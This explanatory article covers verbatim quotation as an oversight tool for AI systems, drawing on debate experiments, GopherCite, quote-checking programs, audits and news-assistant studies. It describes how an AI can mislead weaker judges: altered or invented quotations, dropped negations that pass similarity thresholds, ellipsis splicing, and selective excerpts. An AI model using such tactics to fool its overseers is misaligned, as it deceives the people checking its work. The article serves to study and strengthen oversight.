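# Verbatim quotation as a checkable signal for overseeing AI systems

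## What a checked quotation tells an overseer

Verbatim quotation is a method for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) systems in which the overseer requires the system to support each claim with an exact quotation from its source, and a program then searches the source for the quoted words. The method suits cases in which the overseer, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, cannot read everything the system has read. The overseer can learn from the search whether the words are in the source without having to trust the system. The search does not establish whether the words support the claim, which is the harder part of checking it.

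### The oversight problem

Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the accuracy of a rating depends on how well the rater understands the answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a recorded talk by Michael (2024), gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or a scientific experiment. Someone who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, so cannot give feedback that would improve it.

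An AI system can have an advantage over its overseer because it has read more or because it understands more. Quotation helps mainly when the system has read more, since an exact quotation from a proof does little for a reader who cannot follow the proof. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that earlier experiments with AI debaters mostly created the gap between debater and judge artificially, by hiding a text from the judge. They expect the gap to extend to mathematics, logic and creativity as well in the long run.

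The gap between what AI writes and what people read is already wide. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before it exceeds what experts can understand, and they cite an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more. They also found no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so what is known about such protocols comes from experiments.

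Human review is expensive, so developers hand part of the work to other models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes cheap AI judges that score a system's outputs during training and monitor them afterwards, and warns that these judges will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee. Below, "overseer" and "judge" refer to both people and such models.

Most of the experiments use one of two protocols. In consultancy, one AI system or human expert argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong. The judge may ask questions before choosing an answer. In debate, two AI systems or human experts argue for opposing answers, and each can attack the other's case. The judge reads the exchange and picks an answer.

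### What an argument, a paraphrase and a quotation cost to check

A small invented example will serve throughout. A test report on a pump reads, in full:

> The pump passed its pressure test. It failed its heat test twice. After a repair it passed the heat test once. The committee did not find the pump safe for continuous use.

Suppose an AI system has read this report and hundreds of others, and an overseer who has read none of them asks whether the pump can run continuously.

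The system could argue that the repair removed the fault behind the heat failures, that the later pass confirms this, and that the pump can therefore run. To check this argument, the overseer has to know something about pumps and weigh every step. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) borrow a distinction from complexity theory between answers that are easy to compute (the class P) and answers that are easy to check once someone supplies them (the class NP). Many arguments are neither easy to compute nor easy to check, because a flaw can be too subtle for the judge to see without help. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) add that even a plausible explanation from a model may not describe how the model reached its answer.

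Their remedy is to replace one large check with many small ones. They count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the system replies. For example, if a conference schedule must meet J requirements about speakers and rooms, an organiser who tests one at random will catch a schedule that contains a conflict with probability at least 1/J. With 20 requirements, a single test may miss the conflict up to 95% of the time, and ten independent tests may still miss it about 60% of the time. These tests often miss conflicts, but the organiser knows the odds in advance, whereas nobody knows how likely they are to notice a false claim by reading an argument and judging whether it is convincing.

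A paraphrase with a citation takes less expertise to check but more time. To check "According to the test report, the pump passed its heat test after a repair", the overseer must find the relevant passage in the report and compare the wording. This is quick if the report is four sentences long. But in practice citations tend to point to whole web pages, papers or sections of guidelines, as *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes of systems that answer clinical questions. A clinician short of time may not search for the passage. Readers also tend to treat a citation as proof in itself, so an unchecked one can do harm.

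An overseer can search the source for an exact quotation to confirm that it is real, which is the first part of the job. Bowman and colleagues asked people questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and gave them five minutes per question and an unreliable AI assistant. The instructions suggested asking the assistant for relevant passages and searching the story to confirm that a verbatim quotation was real. One participant called asking for a quotation the "most reliable strategy". Participants could often check paraphrases too, by searching for a distinctive term such as "radium gun", but they still had to read the surrounding passage and interpret it.

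Participants answered 76.8% of the questions correctly with the assistant and 48.6% without it, while the model answering directly got 59.2%. The four participants could use the assistant however they liked, so these figures measure its help in general rather than the effect of quotation. The experiment's evidence for quotation comes from the participants' notes.

Quotations are easy to check, but they can't cover every claim that follows from the sources. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of claims that no short quotation can support. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher" directly, a system would have to quote the occupation of every president. A statistical claim, such as the share of Wikipedia's plant articles that contain the word "foam", isn't in any sentence the system could quote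 until someone does the count. An overseer who accepted only quoted claims would have to reject such answers or find another way to check them.

### Where the idea came from

The original proposal for AI debate requires evidence to be fixed and checkable. Irving and colleagues considered questions about material too large for a judge to take in, such as a ten-gigapixel image of the sky or the whole internet. They let the debaters reveal small parts of it, and wrote that debate works only if the revealed part "cannot be a lie", because two parties cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody uncovers the coin. In their small experiment, the evidence was single pixels. Two agents competed to convince a classifier that was given only six pixels of an image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

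*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to text. Its agents could only pick sentences from a passage, so they could not misquote it. A language model that writes freely, by contrast, can make up a fluent quotation in the style of the source.

Menick and colleagues built GopherCite, a question-answering model from DeepMind that attaches a quotation from a web page to each answer. They contrasted it with LaMDA, a dialogue model that showed users only a web address and left the checking to them. In GopherCite, a fixed notation marks where the quotation begins and ends, so software can guarantee that it matches the source verbatim, while people judge whether it supports the answer.

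Later systems keep this division. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a program to mark each of the debaters' quotations as verified or unverified. They told the judge, who could not see the text, to trust only the verified ones. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) trace their fact-checking procedure to debates of that kind. Their code checks every quotation, and a separate model then judges what the quotation establishes without being told which side offered it.

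### Presence, support, fair selection and source reliability

Suppose the system answers the overseer's question about the pump by saying that the committee did "find the pump safe for continuous use". Those seven words appear consecutively in the last sentence of the test report, so a program that searches the report will find an exact match. But the quotation omits the word "not" that comes immediately before them, which reverses the meaning.

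A quotation can match its source even when the answer that uses it is false, so "the quotation checks out" must cover more than one question. There are four, and a quotation can pass on any one of them and fail on another.

| Property | The question | How it can fail with the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Do the quoted words occur in the named source? | The system quotes "The committee approved the pump", which is nowhere in the report |
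| Support | Are the quoted words, read in context, enough to establish the whole claim? | The system quotes "The pump passed its pressure test" to show that the pump passed every test |
| Fair selection | Does the impression the quotation gives survive the rest of the source? | The system quotes "After a repair it passed the heat test once" and stops there |
| Source reliability | Is the source's own statement true? | A faulty gauge gave the pressure reading |

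Of these questions, a program can settle only whether the quoted words appear in the source. It compares the quotation with the source under a fixed rule, so anyone who runs the same rule gets the same result. By the standard that Zhang, Foster and Sedoc set, this search is an excellent test of the quotation but doesn't test the claim. It catches invented wording, but it has no known chance of exposing a false claim that rests on a real quotation.

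Judging whether a passage supports a claim requires a reader who understands both. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, built a procedure in which human annotators judge whether identified sources support a model's statements. Menick and colleagues told their raters to count an answer as supported only if the evidence convinced them that the whole answer was true, with no further information needed. Requiring full support matters because, in the clinical tests of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, claude-opus-5 attached real quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully substantiated only 37.1% of them.

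Sometimes the mismatch between an answer and the passage offered for it is obvious. In a conversation that Bowman and colleagues print, a participant wants to know what a space captain lost by spending a night in a pleasure palace, and asks for the excerpt that gives the answer. The assistant replies that the visit let a pirate escape, but the passage it offers as evidence describes a love letter and a dancer and never mentions the pirate.

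A language model can replace a person in judging whether a quotation supports a claim, but its judgement may be wrong, whereas a string match is reproducible. In the fact-checking experiments of Pavlíček and colleagues, every certified verdict rested on quotations that had passed both the code's check and the auditing model's judgement. Between 77% and 81% of these verdicts were correct.

The pump excerpt fails on support because anyone who reads it in context sees the "not". An overseer sees it only if the screen also shows the surrounding text. GopherCite's raters judged each answer from the quotation and the title of its page, and the model that scored support for Zhang, Chen and colleagues received only the question, the claim and the quotations. A judge with so little context would have good reason to accept "find the pump safe for continuous use" as full support. Scores from such judges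 measure how well the quoted words, read out of context, fit the claim, which is a weaker property than support as defined in the table.

Fair selection is even harder to check, because the evidence against a quotation is in the unquoted part of the source. "After a repair it passed the heat test once" is a complete sentence, and it fully supports the claim that the repaired pump passed a heat test. An overseer who reads only that sentence will still get the wrong idea of the pump, because they won't know about the two earlier failures or the committee's conclusion.

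Perez and colleagues measured how much one exact quotation can change people's answers. Participants answered exam questions about a passage they could not see. With no quotation, they chose a given wrong answer 15.8% of the time. When an agent quoted one sentence from the passage to promote that answer, they chose it about 31% of the time. Quoting a sentence to promote the right answer raised its share from 52.5% to about 75%. The agent could therefore inform or mislead participants by choosing which sentence to quote, even though every quotation was exact.

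Comparing a quotation with its source doesn't show whether the source is reliable. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that reported the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported. Menick and colleagues think the format itself encourages such answers, because a truthful system has nothing to quote if no page states that the drink does not make wings grow. To find out whether the pump's pressure reading was right, an overseer has to look beyond the report, to the gauge or a second test.

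## Checking that the quoted words are in the source

Developers of a program that checks whether quoted words are in the source have to decide which text it searches and how closely the words must match. How close a match they require can change the result a great deal. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EVis+*, audited 1,338 passages that an AI system had offered as quotations from research papers. About 24% pass if only verbatim copies count, 66% if near copies also count, and 93% if paraphrases count as well.

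### The steps of the check

The builder first saves a fixed copy of the source text, so that everyone who repeats the check searches the same words. The pump report is four sentences of plain text, but many sources are web pages or PDF files that someone has to convert. Zhang and colleagues turned four clinical guidelines into one plain-text file per section and had a model, gpt-4o, transcribe the tables and figures. If gpt-4o misread a number in a table, a quotation with the wrong number would still match. Pavlíček and colleagues searched answers that human annotators had written from web pages, so a match shows that the words are in an annotator's answer, which may differ from the page.

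Next, the program looks up the passage that the AI system cites. In the clinical tests, the model marked each claim with a quotation and the identifier of a guideline section, and the program searched only that section. A program can instead search every source. It will then find real quotations that carry the wrong citation, but it will also match more short phrases by chance.

The program then normalises the quotation and the source by removing differences in case, spacing, punctuation or typography. Zhang and colleagues convert both texts to lower case, replace curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, collapse repeated spaces into one, and remove reference markers, bullets and table markup. Pavlíček and colleagues change only quotation marks, dashes and spaces. Heavier normalisation can remove differences that matter. Converting to lower case makes "US" and "us" identical,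 and a program that deleted all punctuation would turn 1.5 into 15, so a quotation giving ten times the dose in the source could pass.

The program then compares the two texts and returns the position of any match. For "find the pump safe for continuous use", it would return characters 134 to 170 of the pump report. With this position, the overseer's screen can show the words on either side, which here include "did not". The position has to refer to the original text, because normalisation shifts the characters and a position in the normalised text would put the highlight in the wrong place.

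If the program finds no match, it can drop the quotation, ask the model for another one, or show the unmatched one to the overseer with a warning.

### Exact and approximate matches

Under the strictest rule, the program accepts a quotation only if the source contains exactly the same unbroken string of characters. This rule rejects a quotation that differs from the source by only one capital letter, so most builders search the normalised text instead.

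Some also let the writer leave out words and mark the gap with an ellipsis. Zhang and colleagues split such a quotation at the ellipsis and look for each fragment in the cited section, in the original order. They ignore fragments shorter than ten characters and require at least two longer ones. Under this rule, a system could quote the pump report as "The pump passed its … heat test twice". Both fragments are in the report in that order, but the first comes from the sentence about the pressure test, and the pump failed its heat test twice. The program would also miss an invented phrase shorter than ten characters between two ellipses. Pavlíček and colleagues accept only unbroken quotations and tell their models to quote separate passages separately, so a reader can at least see that the passages are separate.

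A program can also accept quotations that are nearly right. It first works out the edit distance d(a, b), which is the smallest number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the quotation a into the source passage b. Three wrong characters matter more in a short quotation than in a long one, so the program divides by the length of the longer text:

normalised edit distance = d(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

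similarity = 1 − normalised edit distance

Suppose the program accepts any similarity of at least 90%, and a system quotes the report as "The committee did find the pump safe for continuous use." The quotation leaves out "not" and the space after it from a 60-character sentence, so the edit distance is 4 and the similarity is 1 − 4/60, or 93.3%. The program accepts the quotation, although it reverses the committee's finding. Counting words instead of characters would not prevent this, because one missing word out of eleven leaves a similarity of 90.9%.

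A harmless slip can score lower. According to the report, the pump "passed the heat test once". If the system writes "passed its heat test once", three of the 25 characters are wrong, so the similarity is 88% and the program rejects the quotation.

The table applies four rules to the pump report. The last column compares each quotation with the most similar stretch of the report.

| Quotation | Exact | Normalised | Normalised, with elision | At least 90% similar |
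|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the committee did not find the pump safe" | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| "passed its heat test once" | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| "The pump passed its … heat test twice" | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| "The committee did find the pump safe for continuous use" | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| "find the pump safe for continuous use" | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

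Normalised matching without elision does best here. It accepts the honest quotation in the first row and rejects both false ones. No rule catches the misleading excerpt in the last row, because its words are in the report.

Raising the similarity threshold doesn't solve the problem. At 90%, a system can drop "not" from any passage of 40 characters or more and still pass. In the clinical tests, the models' average quotation length ranged from 108 to 208 characters. For a 200-character passage, the threshold would have to be above 98% to catch a missing "not" and above 99.5% to catch one wrong digit, which is close to requiring an exact match.

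### Short quotations, scans, translations and changing pages

Very short quotations match too easily. Almost any long document about pumps contains the word "safe", so the overseer learns very little from finding it there. Builders therefore set a minimum length. Pavlíček and colleagues, for example, require at least two words and eight characters, which "the pump" just meets. A higher minimum would exclude more chance matches, but it would also exclude short pieces of useful evidence, such as a date or a dose.

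Scanned documents cause the opposite problem. If the software that reads the scan turns "heat" into "beat", an accurate quotation from the printed page will fail an exact check. A similarity threshold would accept it, but would also accept altered quotations like the one above. When the source matters, it is safer to correct the saved text against the image of the page and then require an exact match. Tables also need care, because a number copied from one may mean nothing without its row and column headings.

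A translated quotation can't match the original text. If the pump report were in German, the system would have to quote the German words for the program to check and give an English translation separately. The overseer would still need someone to check the translation.

Web pages also change. A news site may correct an article after an AI system has quoted it, so an accurate quotation may no longer appear on the page. With a dated copy of the page, the program can still check the quotation against the words the system saw, although an overseer who follows the link may find different words.

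### Strictness and the verified-quotation tag

It is usually worse for a program to accept an altered quotation than to reject an accurate one, because the overseer then trusts words that the source does not contain and has no reason to look again. If the program rejects an accurate quotation, the overseer loses a piece of evidence or has to look for it by hand, but the model can easily copy the passage again. Strict matching is harder to justify if the model gets only one attempt or the saved text is full of scanning errors. In those cases, the program can use a similarity score to find the likely passage and then show the overseer the source's wording instead of the model's.

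*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a strict check on quotations. Debaters based on Anthropic's Claude 2 model argued over a passage that the judge model could not see, and had to put their quotations inside p_quote tags. A program then searched the passage with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. It changed the tag to v_quote if it verified the quotation and to u_quote if it did not, so a harmless copying error got the same tag as an invented quotation. Like Khan and colleagues, the researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations, which ruled out words in ordinary quotation marks.

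This spares the judge from guessing whether a faulty quotation is a mistake or a lie, but an honest debater can lose good evidence over a mistake. The researchers set no maximum length, so a debater could have quoted the whole passage, but they found that the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% as they trained it alongside the debaters. They did not report results for the same debates without tags, so it is unclear how much the tags helped.

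### An audit of 1,338 quotations

EVis+, the system in the audit at the start of this section, helps geoscientists compare their data with published findings. Its language model, GPT-5-mini, reads a collection of papers and writes summaries of what they found, with quoted passages as evidence. Yang and colleagues checked every quoted passage in 394 of these summaries, which came from eight collections of papers in geoscience, architecture and computer science. A program normalised case, punctuation and hyphenation, then found the run of sentences in the collection most similar to each passage.

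| Match with the papers | Share of the 1,338 passages |
|---|---|
| Verbatim | 24.1% |
| Near-verbatim (at least 90% similar) | 41.9% |
| Paraphrased (60% to 90% similar) | 26.8% |

Yang and colleagues count all three groups as "grounded", for a total of 92.7%. This is a reasonable way to check that a passage comes from somewhere in the papers, but a poor test of whether it is a quotation. "The committee found the pump safe for continuous use" is 85% similar to the sentence in the pump report, so it would count as grounded. Some of the near matches may be accurate copies that differ only because of how software extracted the text from the PDFs. The audit does not separate these from the model's copying errors.

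The low verbatim rate is probably due more to the system than to the model's ability to copy, since GPT-5-mini copied 96.7% of its quotations exactly in the clinical tests, where the prompt required exact wording.

The audit also found that the system had named the right paper for 95.4% of the 1,240 grounded passages, but for only 82.6% of those in the hydrogeology collection. A reader checking one of the 57 misattributed passages would have searched the wrong paper.

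### Altered quotations in news answers

Journalists have found similar errors in AI assistants that the public uses. In a study published in February 2025, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news and had its journalists review the answers. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article cited.

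The BBC then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, on a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). It covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 2,709 answers that the four assistants gave in May and June 2025. Direct quotations appeared in 1,053 answers, and the journalists found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of those answers. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often.

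The 13% and the 12% don't show whether the assistants improved, because the first is a share of quotations and the second is a share of answers, each of which may contain several quotations. The second study also counted quotations that named the wrong speaker.

Some of the errors were invented or altered quotations. When the BBC asked why refuse workers in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave two quotations that the journalists could not find anywhere. It also changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". In an answer for Radio France, Gemini added words to a line from a broadcast. An exact search of the cited sources would have caught all of these errors.

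The assistants seem to have improved overall between the two rounds, judging by the BBC's own results. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem, which includes faulty quotations, fell from 31% to 25%. But the EBU gives no separate trend for quotations, and the two rounds tested different versions of some products. The later round tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash, so its figures describe the assistants of mid-2025.

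The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), an article about an EBU event in Geneva, still cited the October 2025 results.

### Speaker, context and truth

An exact match does not show who said the words. In one answer for the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, ChatGPT quoted Volodymyr Zelensky as calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". The cited article contained those words but correctly attributed them to a minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Normalisation that removes quotation marks can also hide where a speaker's words end. In an answer for Radio-Canada, ChatGPT said Justin Trudeau had described US tariffs as a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had called them "a very stupid thing to do", and several outlets had reported that he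 denounced a "stupid" trade war. A program that ignores quotation marks will match the whole phrase in such an article, although only "stupid" is Trudeau's word.

A match also doesn't show what the passage was about. Pavlíček and colleagues gave their fact-checking system the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, along with passages written for other claims. The system quoted one that mentioned "A prank website called React 365". The passage was about an unrelated news story and shared only the number with the claim. The code confirmed that the quotation was in the passage, the auditing model treated it as evidence against the claim, and the system labelled the claim "refuted". A match doesn't show the tone of a passage either. The line that Gemini altered for Radio France came from a satirical programme, and Gemini used it as evidence that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute.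 If Gemini had quoted the line exactly, it would still have presented a joke as news.

Finally, the source may be wrong. One of the researchers who assessed the EVis+ summaries noticed that a summary faithfully reported a paper's claim of 99% classification accuracy, but judged the figure implausible.

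## Getting a model to quote exactly

A program that checks quotations can reject a bad one but can't replace it. Developers have five main ways to make a model copy accurately, but only two of them, constrained decoding and pointers, guarantee that the quoted words are in the source.

| Method | What the developer does | Guarantees presence? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks the model for exact wording | No |
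| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model on examples of good quotations | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains the model to write answers that earn a high score | No |
| Constrained decoding | Blocks every next word that would depart from the source | Yes |
| Pointers | Has the model name a location, from which software copies the text | Yes |

### Prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest method is to ask the model for exact wording. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it scores every possible next token and usually picks one with a high score. It copies text the same way, so it can replace the right word with a familiar one even when the source is in the prompt.

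*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce particular passages from contracts, scientific articles, computer code and random strings of characters. Three small open models copied an average of 51.9% of passages exactly, but only 13.7% on contracts. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 56.0% on contracts. Errors included changing "IPv" to "Ipv" in the middle of a random string, and stopping after correctly copying the first sentence of a laboratory procedure, which left out the control cells.

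A string search would accept the laboratory quotation, because its words are in the article. The benchmark's scores therefore understate how often a model's words are in the source. This helps explain why GPT-5-mini copied nearly all its quotations exactly in the clinical tests, where it could choose its own passages.

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on examples of the output they want. Fine-tuning raised the three small models' average to 91.3%, and their average on contracts to 95.0%. But it doesn't always fix copying errors. The smallest model's score on random strings rose only from 53.6% to 56.0%.

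### Constrained decoding

A developer who controls the software that picks each token can rule out copying errors. While the model writes a quotation, the software allows only tokens that continue a passage in the source. If the model has begun to quote the pump report with "The committee did", it can't leave out "not", because that is the only word that follows in the report. But it can still start the quotation at "find" and produce the misleading excerpt "find the pump safe for continuous use".

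The constraint can also force a model to finish the wrong quotation after a bad start. If the model begins a quotation about the heat test with "The pump passed its", the only word it can write next is "pressure", and the quotation will be exact but about the wrong test. When Menick and colleagues constrained Gopher, the model behind GopherCite, before training it to quote, raters approved only 20.7% of its answers to explanatory questions. Raters approved 42.1% when a program instead quoted the sentences that best matched the finished answer. The program always chose at least three sentences, so raters may also have seen more evidence.

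Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that a simple rule of this kind did no better on average than ordinary decoding. It failed on every contract, because the task required the model to put the copied clauses inside a structured data format. Their own system, CopyGen, adjusts the scores instead of blocking tokens. It starts from a margin:

margin = score of the next token in the source − highest score of any other token

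The margin is usually large when a model copies correctly and near zero when it makes an error. CopyGen trains a small add-on that raises the margin where the model is likely to make a mistake and lowers it where the quotation should end. It then copies from the source while the corrected margin stays above zero. This raised the three models' average from 51.9% to 70.3%, and from 91.3% to 95.2% after fine-tuning. But the model can still write a token that isn't in the source, so CopyGen loses the guarantee and the overseer still needs the string check.

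### How GopherCite learned to quote

GopherCite combines prompting, constrained decoding and both kinds of training. It sends the user's question to Google Search and reads long extracts from the results. It writes a claim in angle brackets, the title of a page in round brackets and a quotation in square brackets, with percent signs marking the start and end of each part. If a user asked about the pump's heat tests, it might write the claim "It failed twice", the title "Pump test report" and the quotation "It failed its heat test twice".

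The software uses the brackets to determine which rule to apply. It lets the model write anything in the claim, but restricts the title to that of a page in the prompt and the quotation to an unbroken passage from those pages. Because the software was an unfinished prototype, the researchers also penalised faulty quotations during training.

The researchers had no good set of examples to train on, so they made one. They showed Gopher a few worked examples, had it write tens of thousands of answers, and paid people to rate them. The raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether the quotation supported the whole answer.

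An answer can pass on one rating and fail on the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing that claim. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, because it doesn't answer the question. GopherCite was also asked when the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match. It gave a date but quoted lines without one, and raters marked this as plausible but not supported.

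The researchers fine-tuned Gopher on about 5,000 answers that had passed both tests. After this brief training, about 75% of its quotations were verbatim even without the constraint. They then trained a smaller reward model on 33,242 comparisons to predict which of two answers raters would prefer. They used reinforcement learning to train GopherCite to write answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the fine-tuned version.

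The reward model also reranked answers. GopherCite wrote up to 64 candidates for a question, drawing on different search results, and the reward model picked the best. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. The short questions are 115 real Google queries, and the explanatory ones are 121 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

| Version of GopherCite | Short questions | Explanatory questions |
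|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (explanatory) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reranking helped more than reinforcement learning. On the short questions, the best version came close to the 83.5% that raters gave human-written answers with evidence from Wikipedia. The margins of error are six to eight percentage points, so the gap between 80.0% and 74.8% may be chance. Menick and colleagues instead suggest that reinforcement learning makes the candidates more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

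GopherCite can also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" when the best candidate's reward score falls below a threshold. When it declined about 30% of the questions, raters approved more than 90% of its remaining short answers and more than 80% of its explanatory ones. The reward score worked better for deciding when to decline than the probability the model gave its own answer. All these figures measure whether raters found the quotation convincing, and GopherCite did poorly on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true.

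### Quoting trusted text from memory

GopherCite copies from pages in its prompt. A model can also quote text it memorised during training, but the developer then needs a quick way to check the model's output against a very large corpus. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) built such a check into a training method called Quote-Tuning, with Wikipedia as the trusted corpus.

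Their check uses a Bloom filter, a compact table of ones and zeros. A program builds it by taking 25-character strings from the corpus, using several formulas to turn each string into positions in the table, and setting those positions to one. To test a new string, the program looks up its positions. If any is zero, the string was never added. If all are one, it almost certainly was, although other strings may have set the same positions by chance. The filter doesn't record where a string came from, so an overseer can't use it to find the surrounding text.

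The score for an answer, called the QUIP-Score, is the share of its 25-character strings that pass this test:

QUIP-Score = 25-character strings found in the corpus / all 25-character strings in the answer

Suppose the pump report were the corpus and a model wrote "The committee did find the pump safe for continuous use." The sentence contains 32 such strings. Every string that runs from "did" into "find" is missing from the report, which leaves 15 matches and a score of 47%. The same sentence was 93.3% similar to the original by edit distance, so the QUIP-Score is much more sensitive to a missing word.

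For each training question, the researchers had the model write several answers. They picked pairs of similar length in which one answer had a clearly higher QUIP-Score, so no human had to rate the answers. They then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other and needs no separate reward model.

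Quote-Tuning raised the average score of Llama 2 7B Chat from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions like those in training. Simply telling the model to use only information from Wikipedia raised it to 36.2%. Before training, the model answered that LeBron James had won the most Most Valuable Player awards in US professional basketball. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and said he "won the award a record six times", which matches Wikipedia's wording.

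Even after training, almost half of the strings were not in Wikipedia, and the model doesn't mark which parts of its answer are quotations. Software can highlight them, but the reader still has to check the rest. A sentence can also be false even if each half matches part of a different true sentence.

### Pointers

A model can point to passages in the source instead of writing out quotations. LongCite (2024) numbers every sentence in the source and trains the model to end each statement with the numbers of the sentences that support it. Software then looks up those sentences and displays them. SPIRE (2026) does the same with labels for sentences or paragraphs, and the labels also preserve each passage's place in the document's structure.

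If the model cites sentence 2 of the pump report, the overseer sees "It failed its heat test twice", exactly as written. If the model picks the wrong number, the quotation will still be exact but unrelated to the claim, which a reader can usually spot more easily than a changed word. Whole-sentence pointers also prevent the model from quoting "find the pump safe for continuous use" without "did not", but it can still cite only the sentence about the later pass.

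Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a service for developers who use its Claude models. The service splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and Claude can cite one sentence or several in a row. Claude writes its citations in a standard internal format, which software converts into the cited text and its location. The location is a range of characters for plain text but only a range of pages for PDFs. Developers can also divide a document into their own blocks, but they are then responsible for keeping a "not" in the same block as the rest of its sentence. The service can't cite images, or scans that contain no extractable text.

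An earlier version of the page states that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents provided. Anthropic also reports that in its tests the feature found more of the relevant passages and cited fewer irrelevant ones than prompting did. But the service doesn't guarantee a citation for every claim, so the current documentation tells developers who extract data to check that each value has at least one.

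### Quotations found after the answer

GopherCite writes its answer before its quotation. In terms of probability:

P(answer, evidence | question, sources) = P(answer | question, sources) × P(evidence | answer, question, sources)

The model has the sources in its prompt when it writes the answer, so the answer may well come from the passage it later quotes. But it may also come from a different passage or from something the model memorised in training, in which case the model then has to find a quotation that fits. Menick and colleagues state that their method does not try to guarantee that the quotation is the model's reason for the answer.

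Many later systems also write a statement before choosing its citation. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) distinguishes systems that cite as they write from those that add citations to a finished draft. LongCite cites as it writes, but it still completes each statement before choosing the numbers of the sentences it cites.

An overseer who only wants to know whether the source supports a claim can ignore how the model reached it. Whether the model wrote the quotation or the claim first matters if the overseer treats the quotation as the model's reason, for example to predict how it would answer if the source were different. Writing the claim first may also make selective quotation more likely. A model that has already written "The pump is safe" may quote only passages that support this and leave out the heat-test failures.

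A developer can reverse the order, so that the model chooses the evidence first:

P(evidence | question, sources) × P(answer | evidence, question, sources)

According to *LAQuer* (2025), the model in *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin et al., 2024) first highlights passages in the source, then groups them into one set for each planned sentence, and finally writes each sentence from its set. People took almost 50% less time to check the resulting text, because the system pointed them to much shorter passages. Choosing the evidence first makes the answer more likely to depend on it, but the model may already have been leaning towards an answer when it chose the passages.

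Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document. A citation can be correct without being faithful if the model produced the answer from its training and then found a document that supports it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation can shift to an irrelevant passage. They gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a question and five passages, and asked it to cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences to the end of a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film, and had cited an article about Ledger. When they added "Heath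 Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

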